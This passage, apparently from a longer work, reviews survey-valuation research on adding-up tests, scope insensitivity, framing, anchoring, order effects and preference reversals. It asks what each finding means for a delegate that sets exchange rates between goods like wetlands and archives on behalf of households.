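*Reply to Whitehead* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2020) lists 12 mistakes. The most damaging concerns the medians. Whitehead had added up the medians for the parts, which does not generally give the median of their sum. When Desvousges, Mathews and Train simulated the median of the sum from his model, they got $4,904, 24 times his figure for the whole. They also objected that the first logit mean passed only because it assumed that many people would pay a negative amount for cleaner water. In a further test, Whitehead had treated overlapping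 confidence intervals as proof of no significant difference, which is a well-known error.

Desvousges and colleagues defended the design by saying that they had told respondents about the earlier parts and had checked that the effect of earlier payments on income was too small to matter. They responded to the criticism about messy data by reporting that support rose at higher costs in 12 of 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers.

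Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, conceded the error about overlapping intervals and called it embarrassing. He defended his conclusion with a different kind of interval that allows for the lopsided uncertainty in these estimates. For the logit mean with positive values only, the interval for the whole runs from $234 to $2,062 and includes the sum of the parts, $1,114, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the values add up. He also pointed out that BP had funded the other side's research, though he had worked for Florida on its claim against BP.

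Whitehead's defence shows that the data are weak, but not that the values add up. The interval is so wide that the whole could be worth a quarter of the sum or almost twice the sum. Under all four estimators, the parts added up to between 1.7 and 3 times the value of the whole. The missing payment is unlikely to explain this. If an extra dollar of income raised WTP by one cent, reminding people of an earlier $200 payment would lower their next answer by only $2.

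So the survey is evidence that the values of the parts don't add up to the value of the whole, but one small sample of volunteers cannot settle whether this is true of surveys in general. The original Oklahoma survey, which used in-person interviews, estimated the value of the whole at $279, with a narrow interval of $245 to $328. Nobody has run the full adding-up test with data that good. Whitehead also cites laboratory experiments in which values for ordinary market goods failed to add up, so the failure may not be specific to surveys. A delegate would do better to ask its principals about the whole package it expects to trade than to add up their answers about separate parts.

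### Why people might not pay more for more

Low sensitivity has several possible causes, and only some of them would make it a real preference.

| Explanation | Why the larger amount is worth little more | Is the low sensitivity a real preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing value | Each extra unit matters less | Yes |
| Budget limit | The household has little more to spend | Yes, in trades for money |
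| Satisfaction from giving | People pay to support a cause | Disputed |
| Judging by a mental image | People price one typical case | No |
| Doubt about delivery | People expect the larger programme to fall short | No, it is a forecast |

The value of each additional unit of a good can fall very quickly, and can even turn negative. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about having 300 or 800 wolves in the region, and someone who likes the idea of 300 may sincerely not want 800. Heberlein and colleagues argue that people may also know and care more about a part than the whole, such as a familiar chain of lakes compared with all 2,300 lakes in two counties. But it is hard to see why saving the first 2,000 birds would be worth $80 and the next 198,000 only $8.

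Budget limits cannot explain the bird survey either, since almost everyone who can spend $80 can also spend $90. Budget limits matter more for large sums, but they should not affect barter in the same way, because a household that swaps archives for wetlands pays no money. A delegate that used dollar values for such a swap could therefore underestimate how much its principals care about quantity.

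If people pay for the satisfaction of giving, the amount of the good hardly matters to them. Kahneman and Knetsch took this to mean that the answers have no economic value. Economists, including Glenn Harrison, generally reply that people's motives are not their concern. That reply is fair if the question is whether people would really pay, but it is less helpful for setting an exchange rate. From $40 for supporting wetlands and $10 for supporting archives, a delegate would learn the relative value of two acts of support, rather than of the wetlands and archives themselves. The household might get no such satisfaction from a trade the delegate made on its behalf.

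Kahneman later favoured the explanation that people judge by a mental image. They picture a single bird soaked in oil and turn their feelings about it into dollars, and those feelings are much the same whether the programme saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. If so, respondents never considered the number of birds, and their answers should change when they see both numbers side by side. Someone who truly cares less about each additional bird should still give similar answers. An internal test, which shows the same person both numbers, can therefore help a delegate distinguish neglect of the number from diminishing concern, provided respondents are also asked to explain their answers.

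The explanation with the clearest evidence is that respondents doubt a programme will achieve its stated goal. In a survey that Carson cites, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete programme implausible. People may also expect a small programme to do more than described. If buying a habitat would protect five endangered species, respondents told it will protect only two may assume it will also save the other three. But doubt alone can hardly explain the bird survey's results. For it to do so, people who valued birds in proportion to their number would have to think the largest programme about 90 times less likely to work than the smallest.

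### Carrying a rate to very large amounts

A low elasticity has a surprisingly large effect on an exchange rate. Suppose that value follows a power curve for both goods, so that W wetlands are worth $40 × W^e and N archives are worth $10 × N^e. The number of archives worth as much as one wetland is then

N = (40/10)^(1/e) = 4^(1/e)

Three households gave the same answers, $40 for one wetland and $10 for one archive, but their stated values grow at different rates as the number of archives increases. Matching the value of the wetland takes four archives if the elasticity of value with respect to number is one, 16 if it is 0.5, and 1,024 if it is 0.2. If the elasticity of 0.2 reflects what the household values, the delegate should refuse to trade the wetland for 500 archives, but if people were only judging by a mental image, refusing would mean missing a good trade.

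Matters get worse outside the range that a survey has tested. Suppose a household would pay $40 for one wetland and $64 for ten. Here are three curves that pass through both points, and the value each one gives to 1,000 wetlands:

| Curve | Assumption | Value of 1,000 wetlands |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Value approaches a ceiling of about $69 | $69 |
| Power curve | Each tenfold increase multiplies value by 1.6 | $164 |
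| Straight line | Every wetland after the first adds $2.67 | $2,704 |

We can't determine which curve is right from answers about one or ten wetlands. More respondents would make the $40 and $64 estimates more precise, but would not narrow the $69 to $2,704 range for 1,000 wetlands. Asking about 1,000 wetlands would help only if people could imagine that many and believe someone would deliver them, and the surveys on birds and horse farms suggest that this is difficult. A delegate with a mandate based on small amounts should therefore refer a trade thousands of times larger back to its principals.

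## Experiments on framing, anchors and question order

People who would pay about the same for one wetland as for a hundred may have a reason, since extra wetlands can be worth less. Different answers are harder to justify when the good stays the same and only the question changes. In a framing effect, people answer differently because researchers describe the same options in different words. The gap between buying and selling prices is not a framing effect, because a household that owns a wetland is in a different position from one that would have to buy it. Researchers have also changed people's answers by mentioning an arbitrary number first, or by asking the same questions in a different order.

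### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment, in which students imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the sure programme.

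Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and care less about each additional unit in either direction. Suppose that the value of lives saved and the badness of deaths both grow with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people is then worth √200 = 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 = 8.2, so the sure programme is better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of √400 = 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of 2√600 / 3 = 16.3, so the gamble is better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.

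If the two groups held similar views, at most 22% of people would choose the sure programme under both descriptions, and at most 28% would choose the gamble under both. At least half would change their choice with the description, so a delegate that had asked only one version of the question would have a reliable instruction from at most half of the people it acts for.

People can also reach a bad result by considering two decisions separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance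 of losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. A delegate that collected the two answers separately and acted on both would therefore give most of the first group the combination that everyone in the second group rejected.

### Whether the two descriptions mean the same thing

The disease problem shows a framing effect only if both groups understood the options the same way. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and some people may read it as "at least 200". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure programme, as they understand it, is better in the first version than in the second.

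A researcher named Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the numbers. The gap between the groups shrank to 16 points (59% against 43%), according to Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists. But Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, so the margin of error on that gap is roughly 22 points. When the bloggers repeated the test with about 98 people per group, they found a strong framing effect even with "exactly", so a misunderstanding about the numbers is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

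The effect has also held up in larger replications. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports on the Many Labs project, in which 36 research teams repeated the disease problem and other experiments. The pooled results clearly showed the framing effect, though it was distinctly smaller than in 1981. Across all the project's experiments, whether a replication succeeded depended more on the effect being tested than on who took part or where. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that a 2021 replication by Otterbring and colleagues found the framing effect with both real and invented diseases.

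### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether it affects what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

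Students whose social security digits were in the highest fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the lowest fifth would pay $16, even though the digits contain no information about keyboards. However, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an average bottle of wine and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to buy the average bottle for $25, she will value the rare one at more than $25. They call this pattern coherent arbitrariness because the first answer is partly arbitrary and the later ones are consistent with it.

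In a second experiment on anchoring, 132 people at MIT heard an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds, so they knew what they were pricing. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then stated the least they would accept (WTA) to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, in nine rounds with real payments. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and this difference did not shrink with practice over the nine rounds. But people consistently asked for more money to listen for longer.

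In another version, groups of six to eight people bid against one another for payment to hear the noise. Bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in the high-anchor groups stayed far above those in the low-anchor groups. Agreement among respondents is therefore weak evidence that the price they agree on is right.

Anchoring weakens the internal consistency checks that researchers use on surveys. A household could pass them by valuing two wetlands above one, and every wetland above an archive, even if the general level of its answers depended on a number it happened to see first.

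### How well anchoring replicates

Other researchers have found much weaker anchoring of prices. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis gave students at UCLA a random number from a computer and asked about similar products. Among 79 students who stated selling prices, the correlation with the random number was close to zero for most goods and statistically significant only for a financial calculator. Another 78 students, who stated buying prices, showed no sign of anchoring for any good. The researchers also found no anchoring for lottery tickets. They had moved the experiment from a classroom to a laboratory and changed some of the products, and they accept that such details might explain the difference.

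In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average asking price was 20 cents after the low anchor and 25 cents after the high one. This 29% difference was about half as large as the original and was not statistically significant.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argue in their Data Colada post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the Bologna study was not a failed replication. Nearly half of the answers were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much, and the percentage effect could have been zero, or it could have been larger than in the original. They are right that the result does not rule out substantial anchoring. But the range Maniadis and colleagues calculated for the effect in cents, about −4 to 15, excludes the original difference of 20 cents.

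The much larger general literature on anchoring has similar findings. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a meta-analysis of 2,603 effect sizes, found that a high anchor raises answers by an average of 0.82 standard deviations compared with a low one. If answers follow a bell curve, about 79% of people who see the high anchor answer above the average for the low anchor. However, the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports reduced or no effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well.

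The threefold differences in the business school class are therefore probably unusual. But anchoring could easily be stronger in a valuation survey than in the UCLA laboratory, because respondents may reasonably take a cost in a survey, unlike a random number, as a hint about what a programme is worth. They also rarely have to pay the amount they state.

### Whether an exchange rate escapes the anchor

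Like any proportional error, an anchor that raises all of a person's answers by the same percentage cancels out of the exchange rate, but one that pulls every answer towards the same dollar amount does not. Let g be the strength of this pull:

stated value = (1 − g) × own value + g × anchor

If g is 0.25 and the anchor is $60, the household, which values the wetland at $40 and the archive at $10, would state $45 for the wetland and $22.50 for the archive. The measured rate would be two instead of four.

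The business students' answers allow a rough test, because each student had the same anchor for every product.

| | Lowest fifth of digits | Highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |
| Trackballs worth as much as one keyboard | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Boxes of chocolates worth as much as one keyboard | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The prices changed much more than the rates. The rate between keyboards and chocolates rose by about 60%, but with only 11 students in each fifth, the rise may be due to chance. In the first noise experiment, Ariely and colleagues calculated each person's ratios between the prices of different durations and found no significant differences between the anchors. In the auction version, which used a higher top anchor, the average bid for 60 seconds was 2.8 times the bid for 10 seconds in the low-anchor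 groups and 4.5 times in the high-anchor groups.

When people rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like, their numbers differ widely but the ratios between them are fairly similar. Kahneman and others have compared dollar answers to these ratings, and ratios may be steadier than prices for the same reason. Ariely and colleagues reply that dollars should be less arbitrary, because people know what a dollar buys.

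A survey loses much of this protection if it uses different anchors for different goods. Suppose researchers ask about a wetland at costs from $30 to $120 and an archive at costs from $5 to $40. If people's stated values move towards the costs they are shown, the exchange rate between the two goods partly reflects the researchers' guess about which is worth more.

Anchors can also affect trade-offs that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people at Berkeley to choose between listening to an unpleasant noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. They first asked some people whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink to one minute of noise, and asked others the same question about three minutes. On average, people then accepted up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if the first question had mentioned one minute, and up to 162 seconds if it had mentioned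 three. An arbitrary number had roughly doubled the rate at which people traded one experience for the other. A delegate that opens with "Would you give up the wetland for ten archives?" could affect a person's later answers in the same way.

### First costs in yes/no surveys

In a survey with two yes/no questions, the first cost can serve as an anchor for the second answer, which economists call starting-point bias. The formula above shows why the first vote may escape it. If a household's own value is W and the first cost is A, it votes yes when (1 − g)W + gA is more than A, which is true exactly when W is more than A. At a second cost B, it votes yes only when

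W > (B − gA) / (1 − g)

If g is 0.25 and the first cost is $30, a household will then accept $60 only if it really values the wetland at more than $70, but it will accept $10 if it values the wetland at more than $3.33. People's values therefore appear closer to $30 than they are.

The first anchor people see can also keep affecting their answers after they see later ones. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students whether they would listen to one noise for 10 cents, a second for 50 and a third for 90, or gave them the same offers in reverse order. After each question, the students stated the lowest payment they would accept to listen to that noise. For the first noise, the average was 34 cents in the group that started at 10 cents and 73 cents in the group that started at 90. For the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents was now offered 90, and the other group 10, but the first group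 still asked for less, 45 cents compared with 63.

Earlier choices also affected later ones. At the first question, 55% agreed to listen for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. At the third, 41% agreed for 10 cents and 82% for 90. The students may have responded more clearly to price because they had learned their preferences, or because they were keeping to a standard they had just made up. Researchers who discard the first tasks of a choice experiment as practice assume that respondents are learning their preferences.

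In the Exxon Valdez survey, leaving out the second vote hardly changed the conservative estimate of the mean, so starting-point bias need not be large in a careful survey. The bias matters more to a delegate that acts for individuals, because two households with the same values may seem to have different tastes if their later answers depend on the first cost they were shown.

### The order of goods in a list

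Some order effects are rational. In the Chicago air pollution example, people would pay half as much for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon when it came second. Standard theory would have to attribute most of that drop to substitution between the two improvements, since the earlier payment hardly affects what people can afford. If the two improvements were complements, cleaner air at the Grand Canyon should be worth more when it comes second.

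Theory also predicts that the order will not change the total for the same package, and in the Chicago example it did not. It predicts no order effect when people know that only one of their answers will count, because they never have to pay for the earlier goods.

In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 90 students to price a noise at three durations, starting with either the shortest or the longest. The order should have mattered little, since earlier research had found that people hardly get used to such sounds or become more sensitive to them.

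| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |
| Longest price divided by shortest | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The students' first answers were fairly close, $3.78 for the shortest noise and $5.16 for one six times as long. They then adjusted up or down from there. The elasticity of price with respect to length was 0.17 between the two groups' first answers, 0.36 within the group that started with the shortest noise, and 0.53 within the group that started with the longest. Both the prices and the exchange rate between long and short noises therefore depended on the order.

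Ariely and colleagues cite similar evidence from ordinary shopping, where Frederick and Fischhoff asked what people would pay for small and large quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same people priced both quantities as when different people priced each. A household that has just priced one archive may similarly give a different price for four than if it had been asked about four first.

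### What random wording can show

Researchers can detect all of these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, first costs or question orders. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the question caused the difference. But this does not show which answer is right. In the disease problem, it gives no reason to trust people's answers to the wording about lives saved over their answers to the wording about deaths.

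Averaging the versions does not give the right answer either, because the average depends on how many people read each version. In the disease problem, researchers gave each version to about half of the people, and about 47% overall chose the sure programme. If three-quarters had read about lives saved, the figure would have been about 60%.

A group that sees no anchor is a useful comparison, but its answers are not necessarily people's true values. In the first noise experiment, people without an anchor asked for 44 cents on average, much closer to the low-anchor group's 40 cents than to the high-anchor group's 60 cents. This suggests that the high anchor raised prices. But 44 cents may still not be what the noise was worth to them, because they may have started from another number that the researchers did not choose, such as the price range on the screen.

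## Preference reversals between choosing and pricing

An arbitrary number or a change of wording can alter how much people say a good is worth, and asking them to choose between two goods instead of pricing each one can change which good they favor. In such a preference reversal, a household might put a higher price on the archive but pick the wetland when it has to choose. Exaggerating both prices by the same factor cannot cause this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

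### The two bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The first is a safe bet and the second a long shot, but both pay just under $4 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced each bet separately. In two of the three experiments they named the lowest price at which they would sell it, and in the other the highest price they would pay for it.

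| Share of all answers | Selling prices, imaginary bets (173 students) | Buying prices, imaginary bets (66 students) | Selling prices, real money (14 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Priced the safe bet higher | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher | 3% | 13% | 5% |

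In the first experiment, students who chose a safe bet over a long shot priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. They rated their preference just as strong whether or not their prices later contradicted it, so they did not see the bets as equal.

The students who played for real money chose and priced every bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Six of the 14 still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so in some pairs.

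Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported that the effect also appeared among gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, about 88% of all the gamblers put a higher selling price on the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. So for this pair, knowing which bet a gambler had chosen was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

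### How much random error could explain

Careless answers can produce many reversals. Suppose half of the students truly prefer the safe bet, and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in five, both when choosing and when pricing. Then 32% of the pairs would show a reversal, but half would go in each direction.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a more general version of this idea. Let p be the share of cases in which students truly prefer the safe bet, and r the chance of an error in choosing. The share of choices that go to the safe bet is

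p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

As long as people are right more often than wrong, errors only move this share from p towards 50%. Students in the first experiment chose the safe bet 51% of the time, so p must be at least 51%. But they priced the safe bet higher only 12% of the time, so by the same reasoning p can be at most 12%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, and the other two experiments lead to the same contradiction.

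This rules out random error as the only cause, but random error may still contribute. Collins and James (2015) argue that randomness in people's choices and the difference between the choosing and pricing tasks together explain reversals.

### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Plott later named the discovered-preference hypothesis. According to Slovic, Grether and Plott started from 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and checked whether people were naming high prices out of a habit of bargaining.

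The reversals persisted. Real incentives even seemed to make them more common, though that conclusion depends on how one measures reversals. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants. Reversals became somewhat rarer when the money was on the desk, but they did not disappear.

### What a reversal does to an exchange rate

Most of the errors in earlier sections make an exchange rate between two goods too high or too low. A preference reversal implies both that the rate is below one and that it is above one. Suppose a household says it would sell an archive for $45 and a wetland for $40, but picks the wetland when asked to choose between them. Its prices imply that a wetland is worth about 0.9 archives, while its choice implies that a wetland is worth more than one archive. If someone offers the household an archive in exchange for its wetland,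 the delegate should accept if it goes by the prices and refuse if it goes by the choice.

A delegate that followed both answers could also lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this to students whose preferences had reversed. The experimenter sells the student the long shot at the student's own price, swaps it for the safe bet that the student prefers, and buys the safe bet back at the lower price the student set for it. The student is left with no bets and less money, and the experimenter can start again. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after this demonstration. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

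The demonstration assumes that people will buy at their selling price, but many won't. Students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected payout, while offers in the experiment with buying prices averaged four cents below it. Many people would therefore have refused the first sale, but a delegate that treated their selling prices as buying prices would have accepted it.

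### Separating the possible causes

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $7. One explanation is that their preferences are circular, or "intransitive", meaning they prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. In 1983 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory of choice that allows such preferences.

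Another possible explanation is that the pricing procedure itself produces the reversals. Many of these experiments used a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, which sets the transaction price at random. Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, argued in the 1980s that this procedure rewards people for stating their true price only if they evaluate combinations of gambles as standard theory prescribes. Someone whose preferences are transitive but depart from the theory in another way might have good reason to state a different price.

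Finally, people might weigh the features of a bet differently when they price it than when they choose.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed an experiment in 1990 to separate these causes. When they played bets for real, a stated price only settled which of two bets a person would play, so nobody faced a random selling price. They also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash fixed in advance, and then examined the reversals in which this sum fell between the person's two prices. With $5 as the sum, the person above could answer in four ways:

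| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Intransitive preferences |
| $5 | $5 | Price of the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both prices wrong |

People reversed their preferences at the usual rate, 40% to 50%. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive preferences, while nearly two-thirds came solely from too high a price for the long shot. Reversals persisted without the random selling price, so the pricing procedure cannot be the main cause either. Most people's choices were consistent with one another but not with their prices. "Too high" here only means higher than the person's own choices imply, so the experiment does not show that the choices were right.

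### Money counts for more in prices

People put high prices on long shots because the prize is already in dollars, so they start from it and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half of the prize. His chance of winning was 7 in 36, and he admitted that he had not been thinking of the odds.

Tversky, Slovic and their colleagues called this scale compatibility, meaning that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. They tested it by replacing some money prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's pass to the cinemas in town or a dinner for two. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as the theory predicts, but the remaining reversals must have another cause.

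The effect does not depend on risk. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% named a larger sum for the later one. More than half of the participants reversed their preference between the two tasks.

If compatibility works the same way for public goods, a survey that asks for dollar values will favour programmes whose benefits are described in dollars. A household told that one wetland prevents $30 of flood damage a year may put a much higher price on it than on a second wetland that it would value just as much for the birds.

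### The more important feature counts for more in choices

Choices have their own distortion, which psychologists call the prominence effect. In an experiment Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, for instance two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs. When they later had to choose between these options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature.

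In a problem about road safety, one programme would reduce yearly deaths to 500 for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. The first saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. When people saw all four numbers, 67% chose the first programme. Other groups saw only three of the numbers and filled in the fourth to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

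Most people's choices implied that a saved life was worth more than $614,000, but nearly everyone's matching answers implied that it was worth less. Slovic suggests that people who are choosing look for a reason they can defend, and "it saves more lives" is an excellent one, whereas filling in a missing number forces them to think about how much more. Even if this is true, it does not tell us which answer a delegate should follow. Someone who refuses to put a price on lives could regard the choice as their considered answer and the number as something the researchers forced out of them.

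The same problem could affect the household's rate of four. The household might say that four archives are exactly as good as one wetland, but then keep the wetland when someone offers four archives for it, because nature seems more important than records.

### Clean air and computers

Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. When people stated how much they would pay for each improvement, their answers tended to favour the consumer goods. Cleaner air tended to be favoured when people were asked to choose between the two. One choice question asked which improvement was more valuable and another asked which they would pay more for, so even two questions about payment could lead to opposite rankings.

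In a comparison between cleaner air and a better computer, 41% of respondents chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. Random answers would have produced this combination in 25% of respondents. Irwin and colleagues had predicted the result, reasoning that people have nobler reasons for choosing clean air but a much better idea of what a computer costs. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, mention similar comparisons with a better camera and a better video recorder.

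Pricing tends to favour goods with a familiar price or a money payoff, while choosing tends to favour goods that are better on whatever people consider most important. If choices are the better guide to what people value, a delegate that relied on the stated prices of the people it acts for would probably be too willing to give up clean air for consumer goods.

Averages over many people and issues are less erratic. Kahneman and Ritov showed people one-line descriptions of threats to the environment or public health, each with a proposed remedy. Some respondents said how much they would donate, while others rated the remedy or the importance of the problem. The group averages ranked the issues in nearly the same order, though some preference reversals still occurred. This agreement is reassuring if a delegate needs only a rough list of priorities, but less so if it needs exchange rates, because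 Kahneman and Ritov took the agreement as evidence that the dollar answers expressed attitudes.

### Goods judged alone or side by side

People can also reverse their ranking when every answer is a price. Christopher Hsee asked people to price two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw only one set put a higher price on the smaller set, while people who saw both priced the larger one higher.

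Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. People looking at one set can easily tell that broken cups are bad, but few know whether 24 pieces is a lot. The number of pieces starts to matter when people can compare the two sets.

The effect also occurs in a real market. In *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010) describe an auction of baseball cards at a Florida trade show, which was a new version of an experiment List published in 2002. One bundle had ten good cards, and the other had the same ten plus three in poor condition that were still worth about $3 together.

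| Average bid | Ten cards | Thirteen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitors, one bundle shown | $4.05 | $1.82 |
| Ordinary visitors, both bundles shown | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers, one bundle shown | $3.52 | $3.36 |
| Dealers, both bundles shown | $3.21 | $3.48 |

For ordinary visitors, the three extra cards lowered the average bid by $2.23 when people saw only one bundle and raised it by 43 cents when they saw both. Presentation made little difference to dealers' bids. In List's original experiment, which used professionally graded cards, the gap between bundles shown alone was narrower, with bids of $4.85 for the smaller bundle and $3.06 for the larger. Without grades, some buyers may have taken the poor cards as a sign that the others were worse than they looked. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared when every card had been independently graded.

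Alevy and colleagues found less when they turned to public goods. They asked people in Maryland for a hypothetical donation to clean up 500 acres of wetland, or to clean up those 500 acres and part of the pollution on another 50. They also asked a similar pair of questions about farmland. People who saw one version were about equally likely to donate to either, while those who saw both tended to prefer the larger programme. The similar donation rates are unsurprising, because few yes/no surveys could detect the value of partly cleaning up 10% more land. Both programmes also cost the same, so anyone who cared about wetlands had a reason to pick the larger one. The more useful finding is that 70% to 80% of people agreed to donate when they saw both programmes, compared with 55% to 63% when they saw one.

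People do not always judge better when they compare options. In 1992 Max Bazerman and colleagues asked people to evaluate ways of settling a dispute between neighbours. People who saw one settlement at a time rated equal payments higher, but those who compared settlements preferred the ones with a larger total. A delegate that asked its principals to compare deals would therefore learn to accept more inequality than one that asked about each deal separately. Comparing settlements helps people notice a larger total, but they will live with only one settlement, and may then notice the inequality instead. Alevy and colleagues make the same point about public policy, which people mostly experience without its alternatives.

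### Practice, feedback and arbitrage

Reversals often persist when people can trade. Slovic cites reversals in an experiment where participants traded bets in a market, and in another where the experimenters exploited inconsistent answers for profit. He reports that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and later James Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals only by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James are more cautious about Cox and Grether's 1996 paper, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, and say that reversals were reduced. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went equally often in both directions, as random error would produce.

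This and the card dealers' behaviour both fit the discovered-preference hypothesis. But people who lose money whenever their answers conflict will learn to give consistent answers, whether or not they learn anything about their tastes.

### Two survey methods applied to one good

Contingent valuation and choice experiments differ in the ways that produce preference reversals. In an open-ended contingent valuation question, people state a price for a single good. In a yes/no vote, they make a choice, so they are less likely to favour features stated in dollars, but they still judge the programme alone. In a choice experiment, they compare packages side by side, which makes quantities easier to judge but may give too much weight to the most important feature. Two competent teams could therefore survey the same households and report different exchange rates.

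Few researchers have used both methods on the same good, and their results differ in direction. In 1996, Peter Boxall and colleagues used both to value changes in moose habitat that mattered to hunters. Alevy and colleagues report that contingent valuation gave much higher values than the choice experiment. Boxall's team thought this happened because people who considered one site alone forgot about the other places they could go. Gregory and colleagues cite an opposite result, in which people valued cutting the risks from chemical products more highly when they compared pairs of options than when they stated what they would pay.

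Forgetting substitutes would distort the exchange rate between two goods, because some goods have more substitutes than others. Suppose the household values the wetland at $40 and the archive at $10 in a contingent valuation survey. In a choice experiment that reminds it of two similar wetlands nearby, its value for the wetland falls to $20, while its value for the archive, the only one in the county, stays at $10. The wetland would then be worth four archives according to the survey, but two according to the choice experiment.

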